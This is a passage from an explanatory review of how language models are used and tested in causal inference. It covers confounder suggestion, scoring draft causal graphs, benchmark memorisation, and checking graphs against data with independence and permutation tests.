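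*SurroPilot* (2026), which tested models on an HIV trial, had more encouraging results. The strongest models chose covariates about as reliably as experts. One measure was how often, in 100 runs, a model picked two essential variables: the patient's starting count of CD4 immune cells and previous HIV treatment. But both are obvious choices to anyone who knows the disease, and a model that picked every available variable would get a perfect score on that measure.

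*CausalNHANES* (Gao, Lin and Hu, 2026) also found a tendency to say yes. It tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on scenarios built around a US national health survey. In 20 scenarios the right answer was that no causal relationship existed, and every model got at least one of these wrong. Gao and colleagues conclude that models may lack genuine causal reasoning.

That claim is too strong. A model that answered each scenario correctly 90% of the time would still fail at least one of 20 scenarios 88% of the time, and nine such models would all fail at least one about 31% of the time. The benchmark also provides little evidence about choosing confounders, because its confounder task was a pass-or-fail check that didn't count towards the score.

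### Guessing what a graph leaves out

Labelling only covers variables already on a list, and a researcher may be more worried about one that nobody thought of. Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2024), in *Hypothesizing Missing Causal Variables with LLMs*, tested whether models can suggest missing variables. They deleted variables from seven known graphs of 5 to 37 variables each and asked models to fill the gaps.

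The easiest version was multiple choice, with wrong options unrelated to the subject, and GPT-4 got every question right on most of the graphs. In a harder version, Sheth and colleagues deleted two variables and offered both as options, so the model had to match each one to its gap. In the hardest version, which gave no options, the models were good at naming missing mediators but worse at naming missing causes and effects.

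A likely reason is that the graph shows both a cause and an effect of a missing mediator. In one of the textbook graphs, smoking causes lung cancer, which causes an abnormal X-ray. Very few things fit between smoking and an abnormal X-ray, but if smoking is missing, the model has to name a cause of lung cancer, and there are dozens.

If a model's best guesses tend to be mediators, some of the "confounders" it suggests will be mediators too, and adjusting for them would hide part of the effect. The models were from the GPT-4 era, and their training data may have included these well-known graphs, so they could do worse on an unfamiliar question.

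### A working rule

The evidence supports using a model to add candidate confounders to a list, but not using its yes or no answers to decide which ones stay. Opus 4.5's 89% would be a useful start for a team with no list, and a specialist can strike out a bad suggestion more easily than think of a missing one. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), four models suggested plausible unmeasured confounders for published studies.

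Each suggested variable should come with a measurement time, a reason to think it affects the treatment, and a reason to think it affects the outcome. The table gives illustrative entries for five variables that a model might suggest for the placebo arm, where the treatment is taking the pills between the visits at months 8 and 12.

| Candidate | When measured | Effect on taking pills | Effect on death | Decision |
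|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Month 8 | Tiredness; many other medicines to take | Weakens the heart | Adjust |
| Forgetfulness | Month 8 | Missed doses | Possible sign of small strokes | Adjust |
| Blood type | Fixed at birth | None plausible | Slight, if any | Optional |
| Unused pills returned | Month 12 | None; it is a record of pills taken | None | Leave out |
| Cause of death | After death | None | Part of the outcome | Leave out |

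Forgetfulness is included, although the answer key excluded it. Blood type is optional because a variable that affects only the outcome isn't a confounder but can make the estimate more precise. Debertin and colleagues confirmed this in the trial's data, along with the standard warning that adjusting for variables that predict only the treatment can leave more bias. They therefore recommend starting with everything that affects the outcome. A prompt can follow the same order, with a first question about what affects these patients' risk of death and a second about which of those factors also affect whether they take the pills.

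A variable correctly dated to before treatment can still be a collider if it has two unmeasured causes, and only the reasons for choosing it would show that.

Researchers with very large databases may instead use models to shorten the list. *Causal discovery identifies pathways linking physical activity to dementia risk* (2026) did this with UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million people. Models screened the titles and descriptions of its data fields. Several models then scored the remaining fields for relevance, and the fields were scored again using prompts written to imitate different specialists. Human experts curated what was left. Some automatic screening is reasonable because nobody could read every field closely, but experts who see only the remaining fields can't restore a confounder that was screened out. If the experts also read a random sample of the rejected fields,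 perhaps 100, they could estimate how many confounders the models removed.

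## Judging how accurate a proposed graph is

Huntington-Klein and Murray scored the confounders that the models proposed against a list made by experts. Researchers score whole draft graphs similarly, by comparing their arrows with those of a reference graph, usually made by experts. A good score can still mislead, because most scores count all wrong arrows equally, although one may reverse a study's conclusion while another has no effect on it. Many reference graphs have also been online for decades, so a model may be reproducing one from its training data.

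### Counting wrong arrows

Suppose the example of the drug for severe illness gains a fourth variable, an inherited heart condition. It can kill a patient but affects neither the severity of the illness nor the prescription. The reference graph has four arrows:

```
severity -> drug
severity -> death
drug -> death
condition -> death
```

*Precision* is the share of the draft's arrows that are in the reference graph. *Recall* is the share of the reference graph's arrows that are in the draft. *F1* is their harmonic mean:

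$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A draft with three of the four correct arrows and no others has a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and lies closer to the lower of the two, so a draft can't get a high F1 by connecting every pair of variables.

The *structural Hamming distance*, or SHD, is the number of arrows that someone would have to add, remove or reverse to turn the draft into the reference graph. It means little without the size of the reference graph. When Peng and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-32B draw Alarm, a patient-monitoring graph with 46 arrows, its average SHD was 61.8, worse than the 46 that a graph with no arrows would score. Plain accuracy is even less informative. In the 17-arrow version of the Sachs graph in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*,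 93 of the 110 ordered pairs have no arrow, so a graph with no arrows is right about 85% of the time.

Papers also differ in how they treat a reversed arrow. F1 normally counts it as one false arrow and one missed arrow, while SHD usually counts it as one error. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery* (Tench and Demeester, 2026) gives a reversed arrow half credit. Scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable, even on the same graph.

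### Counting wrong effects

Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, proposed a score for graphs used to estimate effects. The SID counts the effects that an analyst would get wrong by trusting the draft graph. For each ordered pair of treatment and outcome (12 pairs for four variables), the analyst adjusts for every variable that the draft shows as a direct cause of the treatment, and the reference graph determines whether that adjustment is valid. If the draft shows the outcome as a direct cause of the treatment, the analyst instead concludes that the treatment has no effect on the outcome.

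The table shows four drafts that each have one wrong arrow.

| The draft's only error | Precision | Recall | F1 | SHD | SID | Drug's apparent effect on death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits condition → death | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1 | 1 | −0.05 |
| Omits severity → drug | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1 | 2 | +0.19 |
| Reverses severity → drug | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 4 | +0.19 |
| Adds condition → drug | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1 | 0 | −0.05 |

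The two omissions get the same precision, recall, F1 and SHD. Leaving out the inherited condition does no harm, because it has nothing to do with who gets the drug. Leaving out the arrow from severity to the drug removes the only back-door path from the draft, so the analyst adjusts for nothing and a helpful drug appears to kill 19 patients in a hundred. Reversing that arrow gives the same wrong answer by turning severity into a mediator. The SID is higher for both of these errors. (Its single wrong effect in the first row is the effect of death on an inherited condition, which nobody would study.)

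In a similar five-variable example from Peters and Bühlmann, one extra arrow leaves the SID at 0, while one reversed arrow raises it to 8 out of a possible 20.

Extra arrows never raise a draft's SID if the draft contains every true arrow, so a draft that connects all the variables in the right causal order gets a perfect 0. Such a draft has the same drawbacks as a bare causal order. The SID can also miss an important omission. If the draft leaves out the arrow from the drug to death, an analyst who adjusts for severity still gets −0.05, so the SID counts the drug's effect as correct even though the graph, read literally, implies that the drug does nothing.

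Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024), in *Adjustment Identification Distance*, describe a family of such scores that includes the SID, and publish free software, gadjid, for computing them. Researchers can limit the count to the treatments and outcomes they care about. For one drug and one outcome, the score is 0 or 1, which is equivalent to the last column of the table. The scores also apply to drafts that give only a causal order. Few tests of language models report any score of this kind, so most of the figures below are F1 scores, which are a poor guide to how often a draft would lead to the wrong adjustment.

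### Graphs the models may have memorised

Asia, a textbook graph about lung disease, and Cancer, which has five variables, come from a public repository that researchers have used since the 1990s. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether models such as GPT-4 had already learned these graphs in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*. Given only the dataset's name and variables, the model recovered every arrow in Asia, Cancer and a third small graph, Earthquake, for an F1 of 1.00. On three larger graphs, with 20 to 37 variables, F1 was between 0.36 and 0.49.

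A model can score perfectly on a tiny graph without having memorised it. Anyone who knows that smoking causes lung cancer, and that lung cancer shows up on an X-ray, could draw most of the Cancer graph. A test that gave the model only each dataset's name provides stronger evidence of memorisation. The model listed every variable in Cancer, in Child (the graph of heart disease in newborns) and in Alarm. Medical knowledge alone would not tell it which 37 variables belong to a dataset called Alarm.

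The same tests on four more recent graphs gave scores near zero, including 0.00 for all four when the model got the full list of variables. The zeros are suspicious, because GPT-4 found a good share of the arrows in two of these graphs when asked to work them out. Perhaps it gave no usable answer when asked to complete a named dataset that it didn't recognise. If so, the test is good at detecting when a model recites a memorised graph, but it doesn't measure well what the model can infer.

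### Scores on newer graphs

Srivastava and colleagues took the four recent graphs from studies published after 2021 and used a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in 2021. Two of the graphs are the COVID-19 ones that Mascaro and colleagues built with 126 hours of expert time. The table shows the results of the breadth-first method.

| Graph | Variables | Arrows | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
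| Asia | 8 | 8 | | | 0.93 |
| COVID-19, breathing | 11 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 19 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| COVID-19, complications | 63 | 138 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the Alzheimer's score as 0.54. On the largest graph, GPT-4 was barely better than chance, with 6% of its arrows right compared with 3.5% for arrows drawn at random among the graph's 3,906 ordered pairs. Asking about one pair at a time did worse than the breadth-first method on all three of the smaller new graphs, with F1 between 0.22 and 0.30.

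The bus figure may understate the model's accuracy. The Swedish study's reference consists of ten arrows that experts were sure of and ten that they ruled out, which is not a complete graph. The scoring may have marked the model down for proposing arrows that the experts never discussed.

The new graphs are harder than Asia because they have more variables, and the medical ones also have about twice as many arrows per variable. The drop from 0.93 to 0.56 therefore doesn't measure how much of the Asia score came from memory. A fairer comparison would keep the graph and disguise its identity. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* did something close to this with 26 published graphs, for example by changing "asia" to "endemic_travel" and calling the field "respiratory_diagnosis". Three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini), with their answers pooled, still scored 0.842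 on Asia, the highest of the 26. The mean across all 26 graphs was 0.572, and the lowest score was 0.253, on a 62-variable graph of childhood pneumonia.

The disguise was imperfect, because the model that wrote the new names and descriptions had access to the true graph and could have revealed some of its structure. The researchers had another model rate every description for hints and found no link between those ratings and the benefit of adding statistical evidence. They did not report the more relevant comparison, which is whether the ratings predicted the language models' own scores.

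The breakdown of errors is useful however much the models relied on memory. The models found about 60% of the true arrows and got the direction right for 96% of those. Only 7% of the false arrows were true arrows drawn backwards. Another 31% joined variables linked only through a third variable, and 30% joined two effects of a common cause. The last kind is worrying because it can make a confounder look like a mediator or an unimportant cause.

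Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, got a worse result on direction. They asked 12 open-weight models about every ordered pair in six graphs, and the models wrongly accepted 36.0% of the reversed arrows and 40.0% of the indirect ones, compared with 28.2% of other wrong pairs. Part of the difference probably comes from how the question was asked. A model given the whole list has to pick a direction, whereas one that answers "does A cause B?" and "does B cause A?" separately can answer yes to both. More than 80% of the false arrows on reversed and indirect pairs had a stated confidence of at least 80%, so deleting low-confidence arrows would leave most of these errors in place.

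Variable descriptions help a great deal on unfamiliar graphs. Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, tested GPT-4o on five graphs whose variables it mostly couldn't name when given the dataset's name and the paper's title. With variable names alone, its F1 ranged from 0.07 to 0.60. Adding descriptions improved every score, to between 0.26 and 0.72. The largest gain, from 0.07 to 0.72, was on a graph about filtering milk, though Qwen3-14B improved only from 0.00 to 0.28 with the same descriptions. Their check for familiarity is weak, because it required an exact match of names, and one of the five graphs dates from 1984. It did identify the Sachs graph as familiar, since GPT-4o listed all 11 variables.

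All these models are well behind the best ones available now. Nobody seems to have published scores for the strongest models of late 2026 on graphs they can't have seen, given only variable names and descriptions. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but it tests whether models can find a graph by running experiments. *CausaLab* (2026) also let models observe and intervene, on small generated graphs. GPT-5.2 made no errors with three variables but did worse with six or seven. The closest comparison may be Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0.551 on the arrows of published diagrams, but it had the paper to read.

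### A near-perfect score on Asia

*Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (Patel, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the Asia graph. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored close to 1.00. The weaker models tended to draw too many arrows, such as one directly from smoking to breathlessness that skipped the diseases in between.

They used an altered F1 that lets a model be unsure. For each ordered pair, they asked how likely an arrow was and, separately, how likely it was that there was no arrow. They recorded the pair as uncertain when the answers conflicted or were too close. Precision and recall become

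$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + \alpha\,UN} \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN + \beta\,UE}$$

Here TP is the number of correct arrows, FP the number of false arrows and FN the number of missed arrows. UN is the number of pairs with no true arrow that the model was unsure about, and UE is the number of true arrows it was unsure about. The weights α and β, between 0 and 1, set the penalty for being unsure.

Suppose a model draws six of the Asia graph's eight arrows, draws no false ones, and is unsure about the other two. With β = 0, the unsure arrows are left out and recall is a perfect 6/6, even though a quarter of the graph is missing. With β = 1, they count as misses and recall is 6/8. Among the real models, going from no penalty to the full penalty lowered GPT-4o's score by about 0.29 and that of the open model gpt-oss-20b by 0.44. Every model scored highest with both weights at zero, so readers need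 to know the weights to interpret a score. Abstaining is still useful in practice, because an expert can then check the arrows marked "unsure".

Patel and colleagues also varied the descriptions. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.293 with names only and 0.842 with the richest descriptions. The larger GPT-4.1 rose from 0.706 to 0.824, so it no longer scored higher than the smaller model.

This test can't separate recall from judgement. A model that has memorized the Asia graph and one that infers it from medical knowledge would both score about 1.00, and GPT-4 could already complete Asia from its name and variables. The rise from 0.293 to 0.842 is also hard to interpret. The richest descriptions included explicit causal hints and information about confounding from which a reader could reconstruct part of the graph, so some of the gain may come from reading comprehension. GPT-5.2's score does show that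 it avoids the basic mistakes smaller models make on this graph, but not how it would do on a newly published one.

### When recall is enough

Srivastava and colleagues themselves give the best reply to this worry, pointing out that most scientific studies mix well-known variables with new ones, so even a model that only repeats established facts can save a scientist time on the known part. For example, a graph of smoking, lung cancer and X-rays is just as useful to someone who needs it whether the model reasoned it out or recalled it.

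A model that has learned from thousands of papers that smoking causes lung cancer can use that fact in a graph nobody has drawn before. Memorising the eight arrows of the Asia benchmark graph only helps it reproduce that graph. A high score on a famous graph could come from either kind of recall, so we can't use it to predict how well the model will do on a new study, even one that involves only settled science.

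*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* tests models on graphs they can't have memorized. It generates random graphs and finds matching patterns in CauseNet, a large collection of cause-and-effect claims from web text. The resulting graphs have real concepts and familiar relationships in an arrangement that no one has published, though a model may well have read each individual claim. The drawback is that a model is marked wrong for correctly drawing an arrow if the web pages behind CauseNet never mention that effect. *CauTion* (2026) takes a simpler approach, adding a new 15-variable graph about an airport to its well-known test graphs.

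New graphs also become less useful as tests over time because, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CausalArena*, any public test can end up in the training data of later models. Their own test, which is mainly for statistical methods, has 1,200 artificial systems, and they held back half of them to release gradually.

### When the experts disagree

A reference graph is a set of judgements. For the Alzheimer's graph, five experts each drew their own version, and these versions differed substantially. The final graph kept every arrow that at least two experts had drawn, so a model can lose marks for omitting an arrow that three of the five also left out.

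A model's score is easier to interpret alongside the experts' agreement with one another. If two experts each draw 19 arrows and have 11 in common, their F1 against each other is 11/19, or 0.58. A model that scored 0.56 against either of them would agree with each expert about as well as they agree with each other, so calling it 56% accurate would be unfair. If the experts shared 17 arrows, their F1 would be 0.89 and the model's 0.56 would look poor. Few papers report the agreement between experts.

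Published graphs from applied studies can be even weaker standards for judging a model's draft. Deng and Du found that 50 of the 72 graphs in leading medical journals gave no justification for their arrows. If an arrow appears only in the model's draft, the model may be wrong or the researchers may have left it out, and the only way to find out is to ask someone who knows the subject.

### Testing a model in one's own field

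Scores vary a lot with the subject, the size of the graph and the wording of descriptions, so a team that plans to rely on a model's drafts would benefit from running its own small test. This could take an afternoon if a suitable reference graph already exists.

1. *Find two or three graphs that the model can't have seen.* The safest are unpublished ones drawn by colleagues. For published graphs, compare the date when the model's training data end with the date of the first preprint, which may be a year earlier than the journal article. The graphs should be about the size of the ones the team needs.
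2. *Have two experts draw each graph separately.* Score one against the other before looking at the model's draft.
3. *Test for recognition.* *DMCD* (2026) describes two quick probes: asking the model to complete a distinctive sentence from the paper, and giving it the variable descriptions and asking which paper they come from. Failing both makes memorisation less likely but doesn't rule it out.
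4. *Write the descriptions before anyone looks at the arrows.* "Blood pressure at the first visit, in mmHg" is fine. "Blood pressure, which rises with salt intake" gives away an arrow.
5. *Add a variable that can't matter*, such as the last digit of the patient's file number. A model that draws an arrow from it is not distinguishing much.
6. *Use the real prompt, several times, in new conversations.* Running it again with neutral variable names shows whether the originals were jogging the model's memory, as long as the new names are equally clear.
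7. *Report precision and recall separately, and compare the SHD with the number of arrows in the reference graph.* A draft with a larger SHD than that is worse than a blank page.
8. *Check the effects that the team might study.* For each treatment and outcome, find the adjustment set that the draft recommends and use DAGitty to see whether it is valid in the reference graph. A draft with mediocre F1 may get nine of ten right, and one with a good F1 may fail on the one that matters.
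9. *Go through every disagreement with an expert.* Note whether each false arrow is reversed, indirect or due to a common cause, and correct the reference graph where the model was right.

If 14 of a draft's 20 arrows are correct, precision is 0.70, but with so few arrows the 95% interval is about 0.48 to 0.86. This is precise enough to identify a model that is useless in the field, but not to choose between two good ones. The list of errors from the last step is probably more useful than the score. If a team knows that its model keeps drawing arrows between two effects of the same cause, it can look for that mistake in the next draft.

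## Checking a proposed graph against data

A team starting a new study has no reference graph to compare a draft with, but it usually has data, which can contradict the draft. The predictions to check come from the arrows the graph leaves out.

### Listing the predictions

If a graph has no arrow between two variables, they should be unrelated once the analyst holds certain other variables fixed. This prediction is called an *implied independence*. The analyst can cover all of these predictions by checking that, among cases with the same values of a variable's direct causes, the variable is unrelated to everything it doesn't affect.

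In the earlier graph with the inherited heart condition, arrows connect four of the six pairs of variables. No arrow joins the condition to severity or to the drug, so if the graph is correct, the condition should be equally common in mild and severe cases, and in treated and untreated patients. Finding it in 5% of mild cases and 15% of severe ones would be evidence against the graph.

As Textor explains, DAGitty's list of implied independences leaves out any that involve an unmeasured variable. In the version of the example with frailty, the only missing arrow is between frailty and the drug. The hospital doesn't record frailty, so the list is empty, and no independence test on its data could provide evidence against the graph.

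### A chain that fails

Suppose that in a draft graph a week of exercise improves older adults' memory only through better sleep:

exercise → sleep quality → memory

The graph implies that exercise and memory are unrelated among people who sleep equally well. If the relationships are linear, the correlation between exercise and memory should equal the correlation between exercise and sleep multiplied by the correlation between sleep and memory. If both of those are 0.5, it should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

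Data from 400 people show 0.45 instead. The *partial correlation* is what remains between exercise (E) and memory (M) with sleep (S) held fixed:

$$r_{EM \cdot S} = \frac{r_{EM} - r_{ES}\,r_{SM}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ES}^2)(1-r_{SM}^2)}} = \frac{0.45 - 0.25}{0.75} \approx 0.27$$

If the graph were right, this would be zero apart from sampling error. Fisher's z puts the difference on a scale where 95% of samples would fall between −1.96 and 1.96. For *n* people and *k* variables held fixed,

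$$z = \sqrt{n-k-3} \times \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = \sqrt{396} \times 0.273 \approx 5.4$$

A value that extreme would occur by chance in about one in 20 million samples, so the chain fails. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) describes an equivalent check, which is to regress memory on exercise and sleep and see whether the coefficient on exercise is zero.

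When a graph fails a check against data, the usual explanation is that it lacks an arrow or a hidden common cause. A third possibility is that the arrows are right but the scores measure sleep poorly, so holding the scores fixed doesn't hold sleep itself fixed. All three explanations in the table reproduce the three correlations exactly.

| Explanation | Effect of exercise on memory |
|---|---|
| Exercise also affects memory directly | 0.45 |
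| Something unrecorded, such as general health, affects both exercise and memory | 0.18 |
| The chain is right, but 44% of the variation in the sleep scores is noise | 0.45 |

The effects are in standard deviations of memory per standard deviation of exercise. The data refute the draft graph but do not show how to repair it, and the estimate can more than double depending on which repair is chosen. Outside information can help a team choose, such as how much people's sleep scores change when they answer the same questions twice.

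### How wrong graphs pass and right ones fail

With 40 people instead of 400, the same correlations give a z of 1.6, and the chain passes. A graph passes unless the data are strong enough to contradict it, so a small sample makes a graph easier to support, whereas in most research it makes a claim harder to support. Even with 400 people, the test would detect a true partial correlation of 0.1 only about half the time. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, add that tests lose power as the analyst holds more variables fixed.

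Running many tests creates the opposite problem of rejecting a correct graph. The median health research graph leaves out 37 arrows, so checking it takes at least 37 tests. If the graph were correct and the tests were independent, about two would still fail at the usual 5% level, and the chance of at least one failure would be 85%. A standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. This makes false alarms less likely, but it also lowers the chance of detecting that partial correlation of 0.1 from about 51% to 11%.

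Reporting each partial correlation with its interval is therefore better than counting passed tests. An estimate of 0.02 from 400 people has an interval of about −0.08 to 0.12, which is decent support for leaving an arrow out. The same estimate from 40 people has an interval of about −0.3 to 0.3, which is almost no support for leaving it out.

A test can also reject a correct graph if it assumes the wrong shape for a relationship. Suppose people who sleep about seven hours exercise more and remember better than those who sleep five or nine, and exercise and memory are unrelated within each group. The best straight line for either exercise or memory against hours of sleep is flat, so a linear adjustment for sleep removes nothing. Exercise and memory still look related, and the test rejects the chain even though it is correct.

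More flexible tests reduce this risk but can't remove it. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) restates a theorem by Shah and Peters that if a test keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% for every possible continuous distribution, its chance of detecting any real dependence is also at most 5%. The paper concludes that useful tests need some further assumption, such as smoothness.

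### Graphs that predict nothing

A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so no independence test can reject it. For 12 variables there are 479,001,600 such graphs, one for each possible order of the variables. The original drug example, with three variables and three arrows, is a graph of this kind.

Assuming an arrow wherever one is possible, as Tennant and colleagues recommend, makes a graph safer to use but harder to check. Drafts with too many arrows also look better than they should, because an extra arrow never causes a failed test if the draft already contains all the true ones. When GPT-4 answered questions about pairs of variables in the Asia network, it drew arrows for 20 of the 28 pairs, which left at most eight pairs to test.

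A separate check can pick out unnecessary arrows. For each arrow, the analyst holds the effect's other direct causes fixed and tests whether the supposed cause is still associated with the effect. PyWhy's *Falsification of User-Given Directed Acyclic Graphs*, a tutorial for the DoWhy library, adds a false arrow to a five-variable graph, and this check finds it.

A weak association in the data is a poor reason to delete an arrow. Chernozhukov and colleagues give the example of an estimated effect of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1. The 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, so the true effect could be zero or quite large. Two real effects can also cancel, as when a drug prevents some strokes by lowering blood pressure and causes as many by another route.

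### Comparing a graph with shuffled copies

Real graphs rarely pass every test, which leaves the question of how many failures are too many. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, answer it by comparing the graph with shuffled copies of itself:

1. Test every implied independence on the list and count the failures.
2. Keep the arrows where they are, but move the variable names to random positions.
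3. Count the failures of the shuffled graph, and repeat with many shuffles.
4. Calculate the share of shuffled graphs with as few failures as the original, or fewer. If it is above 5%, reject the graph.

Every shuffled copy makes the same number of predictions and holds the same number of variables fixed in each test, so the comparison is fair even if the tests raise too many false alarms.

The method also needs a check that the graph is specific enough to test. Eulig and colleagues calculate the share of shuffled copies that imply the same independences as the original. For the chain from exercise through sleep to memory, two of the six labellings keep sleep in the middle, so the share is 33%. That is far above their 5% limit, so the chain is too small for this method. For a graph with every possible arrow, the share is 100%.

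They applied the test to three real datasets with graphs that specialists accept. The graphs failed 8% of their tests on the Sachs cell data, 50% on data about cars and 22% on data from a cloud computing service, yet all three did significantly better than their shuffled copies. PyWhy's tutorial tests a Sachs graph on a larger set of cells with a different independence test. That graph fails 21 of 49 tests but still does better than 99% of its shuffled copies. A rule that rejected any graph with more than 5% failures would have rejected all four graphs.

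Doing better than chance is a low standard. In simulations, Eulig and colleagues report rejections in every setting for graphs with at least 1.5 errors per true arrow. A graph with no arrows has only one error per true arrow, because it misses each of them once. On the real datasets, 0.5 errors per true arrow were enough for rejection. Eulig and colleagues describe a graph that passes as "corroborated (but not verified)".

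The result also depends on the number of shuffles. PyWhy's tutorial uses only 20 for its five-variable example and tests the same wrong graph twice. The first time, the graph beats 85% of the shuffles and the software rejects it. The second time, it beats all of them and passes. The true graph has no failures but beats only 90%, so the published rule would reject it, although the software does not. Several hundred shuffles would make the result much more stable.

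### Graphs that no independence test can separate

*An Algorithm for Deciding if a Set of Observed Independencies Has a Causal Explanation* (Verma and Pearl, 1992) shows that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same *v-structures*, places where two variables with no arrow between them both point to a third. The chain from exercise through sleep to memory joins the same pairs as the reversed chain, from memory through sleep to exercise, and neither has a v-structure. Conditional independence tests therefore can't distinguish the two chains.

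In the drug example, the graph with an arrow from severity (Z) to the drug (X) and the graph with that arrow reversed both reproduce the data perfectly. Take the 180 patients in 1,000 who were severely ill, got the drug and died:

- *Severity affects the drug:* half of the patients are severe, 80% of those get the drug, and 45% of those die. 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.18.
- *The drug affects severity:* half of the patients get the drug, 80% of those are severe, and 45% of those die. 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.18.

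The same holds for the other seven combinations of severity, treatment and outcome. Altogether, six graphs with three arrows fit these data, and they lead to three different answers.

| Causal order | Drug's effect on the risk of death |
|---|---|
| Severity, drug, death | −0.05 |
| Drug, severity, death | +0.19 |
| Drug, death, severity | +0.19 |
| Any of the three orders with death before the drug | 0 |

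If doctors assessed severity before prescribing, and patients died afterwards, only the top row is possible. The team should confirm that the recorded dates show when a doctor examined the patient, since a clerk may have entered the result days later.

### What else can orient an arrow

Sometimes another variable settles the direction. Suppose patients see whichever doctor is on duty, and some doctors prescribe the drug to 70% of their patients and others to 30%. If severity comes before the drug, both groups of doctors should have the same share of severe cases. If the drug makes patients sicker, as in the reversed graph, the doctors who prescribe more should have more severe cases, 62% compared with 38%. The comparison works because the doctor's habits and severity form a v-structure at the drug in the first graph but not in the reversed one. It assumes that patients don't choose their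 doctor and that the doctor affects severity only through the drug.

Assumptions about noise can determine an arrow's direction even with only two variables. Suppose X is −1 or 1 with equal chance, and Y is X plus independent noise that is also −1 or 1 with equal chance. Predicting Y from X then gives an error of −1 or 1 with equal chance, whatever X is. The best straight line for predicting X from Y is X = Y/2, which is exactly right when Y is −2 or 2 but off by 1 when Y is 0, so the error depends on Y. If the noise in an effect must be independent of its cause, only the direction from X to Y fits.

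This method fails when the relationship is a straight line and both the cause and the noise follow a bell curve, as Batool and colleagues note, because the errors then look the same in both directions. Many medical measurements are close to bell-shaped, so the method often gives little evidence about direction. It also requires that no hidden variable affects both X and Y, and it doesn't suit yes-or-no columns like those in the drug example.

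Unusual events offer another clue. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, start from the principle that a weak outlier rarely causes a strong one. Suppose a fault begins at a known point in a computer system, and a graph makes response time an effect of memory use. If response time is extreme while memory use is ordinary, the graph explains the event badly. With ten variables besides the source of the fault, one value that should occur only once in 1,000 times, given its supposed causes, yields a p-value of about 0.01. A single event can therefore be enough to reject a graph. (An experiment that sets one variable is stronger evidence about direction, where a team can run one.)

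### Letting the model revise its own draft

*DMCD*, a system described in February 2026, combines a model's draft with independence tests. GPT-5.2 reads the name, description and units of each variable and proposes a graph, leaving out variables it considers irrelevant. Statistical code then tests every pair of variables in the draft, with a correction for the number of tests. It lists pairs that are related in the data although the graph separates them, and pairs that the graph connects although the data show little sign of a link. GPT-5.2 uses this list to revise the graph, but it may leave a discrepancy alone if the evidence is weak.

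The table compares the average F1 of ten runs with the best published result for algorithms that infer a graph from data alone.

| Data | Variables | DMCD | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chemical plant | 33 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Weather station measurements | 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Computer monitoring (seven datasets) | 7–13 | 0.42–0.82 | 0.27–0.45 |

DMCD had the highest F1 on every dataset, but this mostly shows the value of variable descriptions, which the algorithms couldn't use. Its recall of 99% on the weather data is less impressive than it looks because its precision was 0.61, which works out at about 11 arrows among 15 pairs of variables. A graph that dense leaves few independences to test.

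The team scored only the final graphs, so the results do not show whether the tests improved the drafts. One experiment suggests that the tests add little when the draft is bad. When the team replaced the descriptions of the chemical plant's variables with names such as X1 and X2, DMCD's F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.07, even though it still had all the data. An algorithm using only the data had scored 0.18. The team works for Causify AI, which is building the method into a product.

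### A reason for every failure

A model can nearly always produce an explanation for a failed test. If exercise and memory remain related with sleep held fixed, it can write that exercise improves blood flow to the brain, or that healthier people both exercise more and remember better. Either may be true, but the model could write an equally fluent explanation for a false alarm. In a 12-variable graph with 37 correct omissions, about two tests will fail by chance. If the model explains both failures and adds an arrow for each, the graph will gain two false arrows.

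Each added arrow also removes a test, so a revised graph nearly always fits the same data better than the draft did. In the system by Peng and colleagues, the prompt even asks for the changes most likely to improve the fit. A good fit after such revisions is no evidence for the graph. Eulig and colleagues similarly note that only independences an algorithm didn't use can count in a graph's favour. *From Guess2Graph* (2025) says that its statistical guarantee is exact only if each test has its own independent sample.

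A team with 400 patients could avoid this problem by setting aside 200 before the first test, revising the graph using the other 200, and testing the final version once on the data set aside. If the tests of two correctly omitted arrows fail by chance in the first half, the probability that at least one fails again in the second is about 10%. The real failure in the exercise example would still be obvious, with a z of about 3.8 in each half. Weaker effects are easier to miss with less data. The chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.1 falls from about 51% with 400 patients to 29% with 200.

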